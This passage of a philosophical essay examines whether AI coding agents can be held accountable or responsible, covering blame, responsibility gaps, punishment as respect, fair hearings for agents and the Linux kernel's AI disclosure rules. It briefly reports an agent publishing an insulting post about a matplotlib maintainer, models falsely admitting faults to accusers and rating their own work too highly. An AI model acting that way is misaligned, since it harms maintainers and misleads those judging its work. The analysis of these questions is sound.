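The claim about judgement has held up least well. A coding agent can now defend a design choice by citing users' needs, which at least looks like a justification. The doubt now is whether the reasons it gives are the ones that shaped the change. Tollon's point about regard holds up better. An agent can list the people a change would affect, but we have little evidence that their interests matter to it apart from the task.

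Anger at an agent can still be natural. Tollon compares it to anger at a phone that fails just as you are about to buy running shoes. You did want the shoes, but it would be absurd to take revenge on the phone.

### Accountable but not responsible

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed a compromise in which a program can be *accountable* for what it does without being *responsible* for it. They held that whether something counts as an agent depends on the level of abstraction, meaning which of its features we choose to observe. It is an agent if, at that level, it interacts with its surroundings, acts without direct prompting and adapts. It is a moral agent if its actions can also do moral good or evil. A moral agent is accountable for the good or evil of which it is the source, but to be responsible it would also need the right mental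 states, such as intentions. A search-and-rescue dog, for example, is the source of good when it saves lives, even though the dog is playing a game. Likewise, people could monitor, correct, disconnect or delete a harmful program without first settling whether it has a mind.

The proposal is attractive for software projects, which need to deal with harmful agents now. Smith and Vickers object that levels of abstraction have little to do with how people hold one another responsible in everyday life. If a drug company charges more for a medicine than a sick child's family can afford, the child's mother will be just as angry if someone describes the company as a legal fiction.

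The main problem with this sense of "accountable" is that it leaves out most of what we usually want from accountability. For Bovens, an accountable party has a duty to explain itself to a forum that can judge it, whereas for Floridi and Sanders it only has to be the source of something good or bad. People running a project who called an agent accountable in the second sense might think they had found somebody to answer for the receipts folder, when they had only identified the source of the fault. Finding the source is still worth doing, but calling the agent the "source" would be less misleading than calling it "accountable".

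### Keshet's argument that sampling is not choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues directly that language models cannot be responsible. A language model writes by calculating, at each step, how probable every possible next token is (a token is a word or part of one). It then usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. This is called sampling, and because of it the same request can produce different answers. Someone might mistake the variation for free choice. Keshet's argument that it isn't, and that nothing else in the model is either, has four premises:

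1. Only an agent that can bear commitments can be morally responsible.
2. Bearing commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to regard one's actions as one's own.
3. This kind of agency is what free will amounts to, as far as responsibility is concerned.
4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the capacity to regard their actions as their own.

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, so its intentionality is derived. When someone thinks there is a dog in the yard, the thought is about the dog for the thinker herself, so its intentionality is intrinsic.

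If the premises are true, language models cannot be morally responsible. That would follow even without the third premise, which only connects the argument to free will. Its view of free will is also moderate and shared by many compatibilists, since it requires that an action be based on reasons, not that it be uncaused. So anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the other premises.

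Keshet supports the first premise by contrasting a deliberate lie, which expresses something the liar is committed to, with harm a person causes during an epileptic seizure. Carelessness is a harder case, because we blame a programmer who forgets to put a password on a database even though she never committed herself to leaving it open. Keshet could reply that she is capable of commitments and had one to protect her users, and the premise is plausible with that amendment.

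The second premise is more doubtful because it is unclear how to tell intrinsic intentionality from the derived kind. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we can often treat a system as having beliefs and desires, and some conclude that when this works well enough, the system is an agent. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, whether in a brain or a computer. Keshet answers that neither successful prediction nor matching behaviour makes a system's states meaningful *to the system*, but this restates the distinction without offering a test for it. Keshet also allows that intrinsic intentionality may be physical, so we would need to know what brains have that computers lack. The other half of the premise is more secure, because somebody who keeps a promise has to recognise it as her own.

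Most of the argument depends on the fourth premise, which Keshet supports by describing how the models work. In this description, they learn to predict the next token of human writing, they have little or no contact with the things the writing is about, and even their step-by-step reasoning is more of the same prediction. Part of this is out of date. Keshet writes that sampling plays no part in training, but developers also train coding models by reinforcement learning, in which a model samples its own attempts at a task and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Success in coding often means that the program passed its tests, so such a model has learned from what programs do as well as from what people write about them. This doesn't amount to commitment, but it weakens the claim that the model has only picked up patterns in language.

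The point about sampling is correct, but it proves less than the title suggests. As Keshet mentions, a model can also run without randomness by always taking the most probable token. If a model weighs reasons anywhere, it does so while calculating the probabilities, before sampling. Somebody who tosses a coin between two job offers may already have turned down five others for good reasons. Calling the calculation statistical doesn't rule out weighing reasons, because a brain can also be described as a network of firing neurons without mentioning reasons.

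Keshet's best evidence is that a model may insist in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding. People are inconsistent too, but we can confront them with what they said last week and expect them to defend it or take it back. Keshet probably goes too far in denying that a model's output involves any self-reference, given the experiments that Fenoglio summarises. But recognising a text as one's own is much less than standing by what it says. The argument makes it reasonable to think that today's models don't own commitments, though it doesn't show that no system of this type ever could.

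### Blaming an AI that may not deserve it

Altehenger and Menges (2024) argue in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* that we have some reason to blame AI systems whether or not the systems are blameworthy, though other considerations may outweigh that reason. They are responding to the philosopher Christian List, who sees no barrier in principle to an AI becoming a responsible agent and suggests backing its responsibility with assets or insurance. They object that he leaves out blame, which dominates how people hold one another responsible in everyday life.

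Altehenger and Menges base their case on what blame does for us. Blame may give wrongdoers what they deserve, but they doubt that this is valuable or that blame could hurt a present-day AI. Blame can also change behaviour, and future systems might learn from it as they learn from other feedback. Other uses of blame don't require its target to hear it. When we condemn slaveholders who died long ago, we work out what we think with one another, protest on behalf of the victims, and show what we stand for. Pedestrians could do the same by blaming a self-driving car that risks their safety to save its passengers time. Blame can also adjust a relationship. An employer whose butler neglects the staff plan will give the job to someone else, and would do much the same with software that neglected it.

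Blaming somebody who isn't blameworthy normally seems unfair because being blamed is unpleasant. Altehenger and Menges reply that this objection largely disappears if blame does an AI no harm.

Altehenger and Menges may be right that blaming an AI does it no harm, but a software project can get most of the benefits of blame without it. Maintainers can condemn a change, complain to the operator and stop accepting the agent's work. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, distinguish criticising how a device operates from holding it morally responsible. Much of what Altehenger and Menges describe could be criticism of how a device operates. The employer who replaces bad planning software, for instance, needn't think the software has wronged anybody.

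Altehenger and Menges acknowledge that blaming the AI may also distract attention from a designer or company that is at fault. They answer that sometimes nobody else is at fault, and sometimes the culprit is out of reach while a victim needs support at once. In the matplotlib incident, the operator was out of reach at first, and other contributors had good reason to take the maintainer's side immediately. But they could have done so just as well without blaming the AI, by saying that the post was disgraceful and that whoever ran the agent should come forward.

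### The comparison with corporations

People who think AI can be responsible often point out that we already blame and punish corporations. Smith and Vickers discuss the philosopher Deborah Tollefsen's argument that a company itself can be responsible, not just its managers, because it gathers information and deliberates as a group and can respond to moral criticism. If a company can be responsible without a brain, perhaps an AI can too.

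Bhargava and Velasquez reply that the comparison with corporations doesn't settle whether an AI can be responsible, because corporations consist of people and act through them, while AI agents don't. Most of the usual arguments for and against blaming companies depend on this difference. Punishing a company may push its shareholders to supervise it better, but it also hurts employees who did nothing wrong. An AI has no shareholders or employees, so neither consideration applies. Bhargava and Velasquez imagine a racist programmer who builds an AI that approves mortgages. If he later gives up his racism, the AI will go on making the same racist decisions, whereas a racist company would change if everyone in it gave up their racism.

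They also think that the case for blaming companies is weaker than it looks. If the people who carried out an act were to blame, the company has an excuse, since it can do only what its members make it do. If none of them were to blame, it doesn't follow that the company was, just as a museum visitor who is capable of vandalism isn't responsible for a painting somebody else defaced during her visit. So it may be easier to argue for AI responsibility directly than to establish corporate responsibility first.

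Their picture of an AI that acts entirely by itself fits coding agents badly. An agent's change goes live because a person merged it or set up a system that merges automatically, and the operator can change the agent's instructions at any time. But the comparison with companies still fails. When a court fines a company, somebody feels it, usually the shareholders. The copies of Claude that translated Bun are in a sense a group of agents, but none of them would feel a fine. Bhargava and Velasquez ask what holding a self-driving car responsible for a death would even involve, and whether we should infect it with a virus. They accept that the law could make an AI a legal person, as it does with companies, but that wouldn't show whether the AI was capable of moral responsibility.

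### When nobody is responsible

If the AI cannot be responsible, we look to the people around it, but they may have good excuses. Andreas Matthias named this problem the responsibility gap in 2004. He argued that machines that learn can behave in ways their makers and operators couldn't predict or control, and that it would be unfair to hold people responsible for what they couldn't control. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. If such a weapon commits a war crime, the programmers can say they warned of the risk, and the commanding officer can say he didn't choose the target. We cannot punish the weapon, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a war can be just only if somebody can answer for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using these weapons would be unethical.

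Some philosophers doubt that responsibility gaps exist. Bhargava and Velasquez reject the idea that every bad outcome comes with an amount of responsibility that we must assign to someone, and hold that sometimes nobody is to blame. Smith and Vickers accept that gaps exist but set limits on them. If an AI merely carries out its programmers' will, the programmers are the right people to blame. Otherwise, a gap remains only when nobody was negligent and nobody could have predicted or explained what the AI did.

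Software projects should have fewer such cases than battlefields do. Perhaps nobody could have predicted that Claude would choose 64, but anyone could have read the number in the code before the release. An operator who knows that agents make odd mistakes can also expect some, even if she can't predict which. The remaining cases are faults that slip past careful testing and review, and human programmers cause those too. It may be wrong to blame anyone for them, but the users still need an explanation and a fix.

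### Whether blame is worth keeping

Gogoshin accepts that AI cannot be responsible and that gaps in responsibility will arise, but questions whether we should care. Much of the worry assumes that blame is useful, and Gogoshin cites research suggesting that it is often counterproductive. Blame can make it harder for people to overcome addiction, weaken their motivation to behave better, and teach them to avoid censure rather than harm. Gogoshin argues that the aims that matter, such as cooperating and repairing damage, don't require blame.

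The philosopher Bruce Waller gives two examples. In its early years, he says, Toyota blamed faults on individual workers and fired them, so workers hid their mistakes and cars left the assembly line with several defects each. Later the company treated reported faults as useful information and looked for their causes in how it organised the work, and it became known for quality. Air traffic control made a similar change, and its error rate fell sharply.

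These are two success stories retold by a philosopher who already rejected moral responsibility, and other things may have changed at the same time. But the idea suits software, where faults are easy to hide and many companies already hold "blameless" reviews after a failure. Although an AI agent may have no reputation to protect, its operator does, and she is likely to lie about having read a change before merging it if the truth would get her expelled.

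A project can keep its rules without blaming anyone. Toyota still wanted its workers to report problems, and Gogoshin would allow an AI into use only after the people with a legitimate stake knew how often it fails and had agreed to its role. A project that blamed nobody could therefore demand tests, explanations and repairs, and block an agent that kept causing harm. It would have to give up punishment meant to express condemnation. Some philosophers say wrongdoers have a right to be punished, which would apply only if someone had done wrong.

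### What each rule requires of a builder

Most of the seven rules require an agent to meet only some of the six conditions. An agent that meets the standards and revises its work after review needs control, knowledge and some sensitivity to reasons, but it doesn't need to have feelings or still exist a week later. Signing off requires more, because it commits the builder to answering for the work later.

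Three of the rules combine demands with different requirements, so the table lists each demand separately. A builder can report what happened from its records, but to justify its actions it has to stand behind its reasons. Correcting a fault takes skill, while compensation takes money, which isn't among the six conditions, and the law can require compensation without blame. A project can block an account whatever the agent using it is like, as long as the account lasts long enough. Only punishment requires all six conditions. The entries apply to human and AI builders alike, and some are debatable.

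| Rule | Control | Knowledge | Sensitivity to reasons | Moral understanding | Ownership of commitments | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Disclose who you are | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| 2. Meet the standards of conduct | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| 3. Accept review | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Until the review ends |
| 4. Sign off | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
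| 5. Explain: report what happened | No | Yes | No | No | No | Records are enough |
| 5. Explain: justify what you did | No | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Repair: correct the fault | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Records are enough |
| 6. Repair: compensate | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| 7. Accept sanctions: lose access | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| 7. Accept sanctions: be punished | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

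## Weighing the claim that exempting AI is disrespectful

A builder has to hold commitments of its own to sign off on work or deserve punishment. Today's coding agents probably don't, which seems like a good reason to exempt them from both. But exemptions can be insulting. If a company stopped asking an experienced engineer about her mistakes and had somebody quietly repair them, she would conclude that her colleagues no longer took her seriously. An AI contributor that could answer for its work might have the same complaint.

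The argument has three premises:

1. Holding someone to account treats them as able to understand reasons and answer to them.
2. Refusing to hold someone to account who has this ability treats them as a thing to manage, which is disrespectful.
3. AI contributors have this ability.

If all three are true, exempting AI contributors is disrespectful to them.

Few writers, if any, argue that exempting AI is disrespectful to it, though several come close. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) holds that respecting an AI means giving proper weight to its status and to any responsibilities that come with it. But a community confers that status, so an AI that has never been given responsibilities isn't slighted by having none. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* defends punishing future military robots, mainly because punishment could deter and teach, and because it would do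 justice to the people they harm. Altehenger and Menges defend blaming AI for the sake of those who do the blaming. The matplotlib agent accused the project of prejudice for excluding it, not for excusing it. Support for the argument therefore has to come from what philosophers have written about people.

### Punishment as a form of respect

The most famous version of this argument is in Hegel's *Philosophy of Right* (1821), which holds that punishment is the criminal's own right and that through it "the criminal is honoured as a rational being". *Hegel and the justification of real-world penal sanctions* (Du Bois-Pedain, 2016) explains the reasoning. A rational being who acts also lays down a rule for acting that way. A thief who takes your bicycle acts as if you were an animal or an object, which cannot own anything. By punishing him, the state applies his own rule to him and so treats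 him as someone who can make rules, unlike a dog that takes a shoe.

The legal scholar Alice Ristroph objects that Hegel gives actual criminals no reason to accept that they willed their own punishment, and that he ignores its violence. Du Bois-Pedain answers that punishment is best understood as censure, which recognises the offender as a moral person. She admits that this makes the suffering it causes harder to justify, and she defends only minimal punishment. If censure is what honours a builder, a stern code review might honour them just as well as expulsion would.

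In "Persons and Punishment" (1968), the American philosopher Herbert Morris compared two ways of controlling behaviour, which Michael Green describes in *The Right to Punishment*, his Pomona College notes for a course on the philosophy of law. In the punishment system, everyone bears the burden of self-restraint and benefits from other people's restraint. An offender takes more freedom than the others have, and punishment restores the balance. In the therapy system, crime is a symptom to cure, and officials can treat people before they commit a crime because doing so may prevent more harm. Morris thought that only the punishment system respects people's choices, and that we have a right to it because we have a right to be treated as persons.

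Developers already use something like the therapy system on AI. They test a model for dangerous tendencies before it has done anything wrong, and retrain it if they find any. Morris would have strongly objected to a state doing this to its citizens, so the claim of disrespect depends largely on whether AI contributors resemble citizens in the relevant way.

A distinction Stephen Darwall drew in 1977 clarifies what kind of respect is at issue. Appraisal respect is esteem for how well somebody does, while recognition respect is taking somebody's standing into account when deciding how to treat them. You can think a colleague's code is terrible and still owe her recognition respect. In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), Darwall argued that moral obligations involve demands that people have the authority to make of one another. When an engineer tells a colleague to stop overwriting her files,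 she claims the authority to demand that he stop, as well as informing him that overwriting files is bad. She also assumes that he can recognise this authority and hold himself to the demand. He can make demands of her with the same authority.

Antony Duff sees punishment as part of a moral conversation. *Right to Be Punished?* (Placani and Broadhead, 2020) explains that he wants it to lead offenders to repent, reform and reconcile with the people around them. He wrote that a sane offender has a right to be punished rather than subjected to manipulation or preventive treatment, which "would not address him as a rational agent". He denied that a drug could painlessly replace punishment, because an offender has to come to understand what she did. Retraining a model resembles giving the drug, since it changes the numbers that produce the model's behaviour whether or not the model has understood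 the criticism. Telling an AI agent what was wrong with its work looks more like a conversation.

### Whether anyone has a right to be punished

Placani and Broadhead deny that offenders have a right to be punished, and they test the idea against the two main theories of what a right is. According to the will theory, which they take from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, a right gives its holder control over somebody else's duty, so she can insist on it or waive it. Offenders can do neither, because the state punishes them regardless of what they want. They also didn't choose punishment by choosing crime, but only risked it, usually hoping not to get caught. And the state's announcement that it will punish offenders is a threat rather than a promise, and a threat creates no duty to the person threatened.

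Under Joseph Raz's version of the interest theory, you have a right if one of your interests is a sufficient reason to place others under a duty. Duff's defenders could say that offenders have an interest in repenting and making peace with their community. Placani and Broadhead reply that whistleblowers and dissidents may reject the community's values, and that therapy or reparations might serve other offenders better, with less pain. A duty owed to the offender would also override the interests of victims and everyone else. When President Ford pardoned Nixon for reasons unrelated to such a duty, many Americans were angry, but hardly any thought Ford had wronged Nixon.

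The objection about waiving rights is weaker than it looks. Children cannot waive their right to schooling, and Morris thought the right to be treated as a person was inalienable. Green suggests that Morris could also claim only a right to live under a system of punishment, not a right to a particular penalty. The stronger objection is that there are alternatives to punishment. If we can treat an offender with respect by demanding reparations, respect doesn't require punishment.

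Respect may still require asking people for an answer, which they can owe before anyone knows whether they are to blame. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) calls this answerability. The second premise is much more plausible if "hold to account" means only asking for an answer. A project that asks a capable builder for her reasons and then imposes no penalty has not disrespected her.

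The first premise also needs a qualification, because holding someone to account is respectful only if you are willing to be persuaded by their answer. *Who is responsible?* (2025) cites the philosopher Kate Manne's observation that attitudes such as resentment often serve to keep vulnerable groups in line. A manager who shouts at a junior employee for every fault but never listens to her explanations is blaming her without treating her as able to answer.

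### Children, patients and employees

We don't disrespect a toddler by exempting her from blame. One of Green's students argued against Morris that children and the mentally ill are people, although we don't hold them responsible for their choices. Pomona College's notes suggest that we can treat someone as a person by caring for them. The law supports this to some extent, since infants and people in comas have no duties but are still legal persons, as *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) mentions.

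Exempting someone from a rule is insulting when it denies an ability they have. If a fifteen-year-old lies about where she spent the night and her parents say she is too young to know better, she has good reason to be annoyed. Parents also ask small children for explanations the children can barely give, partly because practice helps children learn. An AI agent doesn't learn from being asked unless somebody saves the exchange or uses it for training.

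Some patients fall in between. Nicola Lacey and Hanna Pickard have written about clinics for people with personality disorders, where staff hold patients responsible for harmful behaviour without blaming them. A patient who smashes a window has to talk about why he did it and help put it right, but nobody tells him he is a bad person. This seems more respectful than either condemning him or treating what he did as a symptom.

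Exemptions for employees can also be partial. A company may excuse a new intern from overnight emergency calls, and she is unlikely to feel insulted, because she doesn't yet know how to restart the payment system. But she would be insulted if nobody asked her about her own code. So the second premise is true only of abilities the builder actually has, and it doesn't support exempting a builder from every rule or holding her to all of them.

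### Whether a coding agent is able to answer

The philosophers who link accountability to respect assume that those held accountable have sophisticated abilities. Duff's offender can realise that she has wronged somebody and feel remorse. In the Darwall example, the engineer's colleague can recognise that she is entitled to object. A coding agent revises its code when a reviewer objects, which shows that objections change its behaviour but not that it has these abilities.

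A better test is whether the agent can distinguish legitimate demands from illegitimate ones. Suppose a maintainer of the ticket site tells an agent to delete the receipts folder, and later a stranger asks for the same thing in a comment. The agent should obey the maintainer and refuse the stranger. But it should object if the maintainer wants to delete the folder to stop customers from claiming refunds. GitHub's agent ignores strangers, but only because GitHub restricts whose comments it acts on. An agent that made these distinctions reliably in unfamiliar cases would be some evidence for the third premise. A sceptic could still say that the agent had learned which demands to obey without holding itself to any of them.

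Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025), in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, start from an account of dignity similar to Darwall's but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that chatbots lack the moral and rational capacities that respect between persons requires, and that people who treat them as moral agents may be violating their own self-respect. The charge about self-respect seems too harsh on someone who types "please" out of habit, but it is more convincing about a maintainer who spends her evening apologising to an agent for rejecting its pull request.

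We shouldn't rely on our impressions here. The Gradient describes an experiment by Kahn and colleagues (2012) in which a robot called Robovie judged a game of finding objects. Every player found at least seven, but Robovie insisted that they had found only five. Afterwards, 65% of the players held the robot at least somewhat accountable, while nobody held a vending machine accountable. Those who held Robovie accountable were right that somebody should answer for the false score, but the person responsible was a hidden experimenter who had controlled the robot throughout.

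I think the third premise is probably false of today's agents if it refers to the ability that Darwall and Duff had in mind. Agents can often report what they did and give a reason for it, so a project that never asks them wastes information, but that isn't disrespect.

### What to do if the AI might be responsible

Somebody could weaken the third premise to the claim that AI contributors *might* be able to answer for what they do. A project would then risk two mistakes.

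| | The AI is a responsible agent | The AI isn't a responsible agent |
|---|---|---|
| Project exempts it | Disrespectful to the AI | No disrespect to the AI |
| Project blames it for a fault | Fitting, if the AI was to blame | Pointless, unfair if the AI can suffer, and may let people off |

Let *p* be the probability that the AI is a responsible agent, *D* how bad it is to wrongly exempt it, and *B* how bad it is to wrongly blame it. Considering only these mistakes, blaming the AI is the better choice if *p* × *D* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *B*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *B* / (*B* + *D*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the project has to think the AI is more likely than not to be responsible before blaming it is the better choice. If wrongful blame is three times as bad as wrongful exemption, the project has to be more than 75% sure.

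Among people, we usually treat wrongful blame as the worse mistake. Criminal courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting innocent ones. Wrongly exempting someone is also often easier to correct, since you can apologise and start asking for their reasons. But blame probably doesn't hurt a present-day AI, so most of *B* would have to come from the effects of blame on people.

The main risk, which Altehenger and Menges acknowledge, is that blaming an AI distracts from the people at fault. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) and Wasserziehr's *Don't blame AI for its mistakes* both warn that this could help companies dodge responsibility.

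The evidence that blame moves from people to machines is weaker. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people read about AI failures. When a failure involved a moral violation, they judged the AI more harshly, but not the organisation, programmers or users behind it. This fits the worry that blame stops at the machine, but it doesn't show that anyone behind the machine was blamed less as a result. Studies of automated driving also disagree about whether people blame an automated driver more or less than a human one.

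A project can avoid much of this problem because it doesn't have to choose between blaming an AI and ignoring it. Uncertainty about AI is a decent reason to question the agent rather than blame it. The project can ask for an account, as the clinic does with its patients, and take only measures it can reverse. Asking gives the agent a chance to answer if it is responsible. Even if it isn't, asking takes the maintainers only a few minutes and may help them find the fault.

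### What human colleagues can complain about

Human builders may object to exemptions for AI whatever the AI is like. Suppose one engineer on the ticket site waits three days for somebody to review each of her changes, and loses her access after two serious faults. Her colleague runs an agent whose changes go live as soon as they pass the tests. When one of those changes breaks the checkout page, he blames the agent and takes no responsibility himself.

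If an engineer has to wait for review while her colleague's agent is exempt, the colleague benefits from everyone else's care without sharing the burden. Morris thought crime was unfair for the same reason. Reprimanding the agent would do nothing for the engineer, because the agent isn't the one who benefits. She would have less to complain about if the agent's changes went through the same review as hers and its faults counted against her colleague. The exemption would also tempt her to submit her own work through an agent, and soon everyone on the site would be skipping review.

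Some differences in treatment are fair. The site might limit agents, but not people, to five open pull requests, because an agent could otherwise produce fifty overnight. It might also excuse the agent from the annual training course on phishing emails. Whether a difference is fair depends on whether the reason for the rule applies to both. If a project requires a named author so that others know whom to ask about a change, it can exempt an agent once the operator's name is on record. Without that name, other people have to work out what the agent was doing, and they have good reason to complain.

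### What injured users can complain about

Users may also be wronged when nobody answers for what happened to them. According to The Gradient, this was part of Sparrow's objection to autonomous weapons. He thought the least we owe our enemies is to value their lives enough that somebody accepts responsibility for their deaths. If we owe that to enemies, we presumably owe some answer to customers whose receipts we have published by accident.

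Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, uses Darwall's idea of recognition respect to argue that someone sentenced to life in prison, or refused insurance coverage for life-saving treatment, deserves a decision by a person who appreciates what it means for that particular life. An AI's decision would lack this appreciation, even if it was correct. She adds that handing such decisions to AI degrades the people who should have made them, because they give up part of their responsibility. She concludes that there is a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases.

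Most decisions about a platform, such as the choice of a font, are not grave enough that somebody needs to bear their moral weight. But Susienka's concern seems to apply if an AI-written rule makes a payment service freeze a family's only account in the week the rent is due. Requiring a human signature may not address that concern, because an official who signs two hundred refusals a day may not appreciate anything about any of them. The signature alone would do little for the family, who need somebody who has looked at their case and can unfreeze the account.

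Holding the AI contributor to the same rules would do little for such users. An agent can write a moving apology in seconds without giving up anything. Users may well think that the AI did wrong, but they still want somebody to explain what happened, repair the damage and perhaps pay for it. If people take on those tasks, exempting the AI does not wrong the users.

### Duties without rights

Employees are held to account, but in return they receive wages and can defend themselves before they are dismissed, refuse an unlawful order, or resign. A project that applied all seven rules to an AI contributor would give it an employee's duties without the wages or any of these rights.

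Holding someone accountable while denying them rights can be worse than exempting them. In the American South before the Civil War, courts tried and punished enslaved people for crimes, while the law otherwise treated them as property, with no right to own anything or make contracts. It would be grotesque to say that this honoured them as rational beings. Coding agents are not in a comparable position, as far as anyone knows, but the history shows that treating someone as responsible needn't be a form of respect.

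Du Bois-Pedain mentions Michael Köhler's suggestion that the serious challenge to Hegel's theory of punishment would come from offenders who stand outside the system of mutual recognition. A justification that relies on their membership in the system wouldn't apply to them. An AI contributor that must answer to everybody and can demand nothing of anybody would also stand outside that system. In Darwall's terms, the project would be claiming authority over the AI while denying it the standing that makes such authority mutual.

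The disrespect argument depends on what we owe AI contributors, because to disrespect someone is to deny them something we owe them. If we owe AI contributors nothing, exempting them can't be disrespectful. If we do owe them something, it is hard to see why giving them duties would be enough. Either way, concern for the AI's dignity doesn't justify binding it to the rules and changing nothing else.

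One might reply that an AI could be responsible without having any interests to protect, but this reply gives up the claim that exempting the AI wrongs it. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains the usual view that moral agents have responsibilities, moral patients have rights because harm to them matters, and all agents are also patients. The robots imagined in The Gradient would be exceptions, responsible within their own line of work but unable to feel pain and with little or no moral status. Giving such a robot duties without rights might be harmless, but exempting it would be equally harmless.

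A defender could instead accept that rights should come with the duties. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) describes Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue. An agent with its own money could compensate the people it harmed, up to the amount it had. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) argues that the rights of AI persons should depend on their nature, which may differ greatly from ours. For example, we might be able to switch one off for a long time without violating its right to continue existing, and wages might be useless to one that has nothing to buy.

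The freedom to refuse is harder to dismiss. Models already decline some requests, but their developers had a large part in determining which ones. People sometimes have duties they never agreed to. A conscript cannot resign, but we still hold him responsible if he shoots a prisoner. However, we also pay conscripts and give those accused of crimes a trial, so even this example doesn't support imposing duties without granting rights.

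None of this rules out giving an AI formal duties for practical reasons. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) points out that corporations and trusts have legal agency without being conscious, because it is useful for arranging contracts and liability. Someone who proposes the same for AI has to show that it would be useful, but doesn't need to appeal to respect.

### A fair hearing for an AI contributor

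A hearing is probably the easiest protection to offer an AI contributor. Maintainers could start by telling the agent which change they are asking about and which rule it may have broken. They would also have to restore its working conditions, including the same model version, instructions and access to files. Otherwise they would be asking one system to explain what another had done. If the developer has withdrawn that version, the maintainers may have to rely on the records alone.

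The questions need care because models often agree with whoever is accusing them. One precaution is to ask the agent, in the same tone, about a fault it had nothing to do with. If it admits to that too, its admission to the real fault is weak evidence.

The operator shouldn't speak for the agent, because she may be at fault herself and could tell it to take the blame. Someone else should read the agent's instructions and check whether it was following them. The maintainer whom the agent insulted shouldn't decide the case, and neither should another copy of the same model, since models tend to rate their own work too highly. Whoever decides should give reasons that the operator can challenge.

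Any restriction should also be reversible where possible. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) consider what US law would require if some future AI systems were persons with a right to continued existence, a status they don't claim for current language models. They argue that the law could still allow a mandatory off-switch, which would suspend a system and store its weights (the numbers that make up the model) and current state. They compare this with quarantine and pre-trial detention, which restrict people's liberty to protect the public, and they want periodic or continual review of whether the suspension is still necessary. Permanent deletion would be much harder to justify.

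A software project can do something similar without deciding whether its agents are persons. If an agent is damaging the platform, maintainers can block its account immediately and hold the hearing afterwards. They should keep its logs and memory files in the meantime, because deleting them would make the block harder to reverse and destroy some of the best evidence of what went wrong.

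## Deciding rule by rule what an AI contributor can be held to

A hearing makes sense only if the agent may have broken a rule, and most projects wrote their rules for people. In 2026 several large projects adopted rules for AI as well. The most detailed come from the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on Android phones and most web servers. Contributors email their changes, called patches, to the kernel's maintainers.

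Unusually, part of the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* is written for the AI to read. The kernel developer Sasha Levin drafted it, and one version of his patch *README: add AI Coding Assistants section* directed any reader that is "an LLM or AI-powered coding assistant" to the rules (an LLM is a large language model). An assistant that looks for bugs must follow a list of steps, but it may not sign off on the result, and the person who submits the patch takes full responsibility. The kernel's developers have so divided the rules between the AI and people. Other projects divide them differently, for reasons that vary from rule to rule.

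### Disclosure

People can usually tell from a human builder's name whom they are dealing with and whom to ask later. When an AI contributes, a project may want to know which person is responsible for the change and how much of it the AI wrote.

An agent can supply this information without understanding why anyone wants it. It needs only a lasting identity and an instruction to state it. In the discussion of Corbet's *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* (2026), the kernel developer Konstantin Ryabitsev reported that he could easily teach an agent to note whether it had helped with the design, the code or the tests. But an operator can delete the note before sending the patch, so the rule has to apply to the operator too.

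The kernel's developers tried such a rule and gave it up within a year. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reported that the policy shipped with Linux 7.0 called for an "Assisted-by" tag on every patch made with AI help. At first the tag had to name the model and its version. Some developers objected that this gave AI companies free advertising, and in August the project shortened it to "Assisted-by: LLM". On 8 October the kernel's annual Maintainers Summit agreed to drop the tag. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* noted that nobody had yet merged the change, but the online rules for AI assistants no longer mention the tag.

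The main problem was that few people used the tag for disclosing AI use. According to LinuxStans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026), about 10% of the changes in the Linux 7.3 cycle (1,884 of 18,533) carried the tag, while one maintainer guessed that roughly 90% of contributors use language models. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others feared a backlash if they followed it. Corbet mentioned in July that at least one maintainer was deleting the tags before accepting patches.

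Because so few patches were tagged, a missing tag was weak evidence that AI hadn't helped. Suppose AI helped with 60 of every 100 patches and 10 of those 60 were tagged. AI would then have helped with 50 of the 90 untagged patches, so a reviewer who saw no tag would lower her estimate only from 60% to 56%. Seeing a tag didn't help much either. Hildenbrand (2026), replying in the mailing-list thread about removing the requirement, complained that he couldn't learn from the tag *how* the contributor had used the model.

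Laurent Pinchart, another kernel developer, wanted to replace the tag with some other required disclosure. He argued that a policy is useful for stating what a project expects, even if some people ignore it. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, answered sarcastically that kernel developers should then stop using compilers too. He expects people to understand the code they submit, whatever tools they used. The comparison is weak because a compiler doesn't make decisions such as how long customers stay logged in. Pinchart is right that such a rule can be worth having, but if many contributors openly ignore it, newcomers may conclude that the other rules are optional too.

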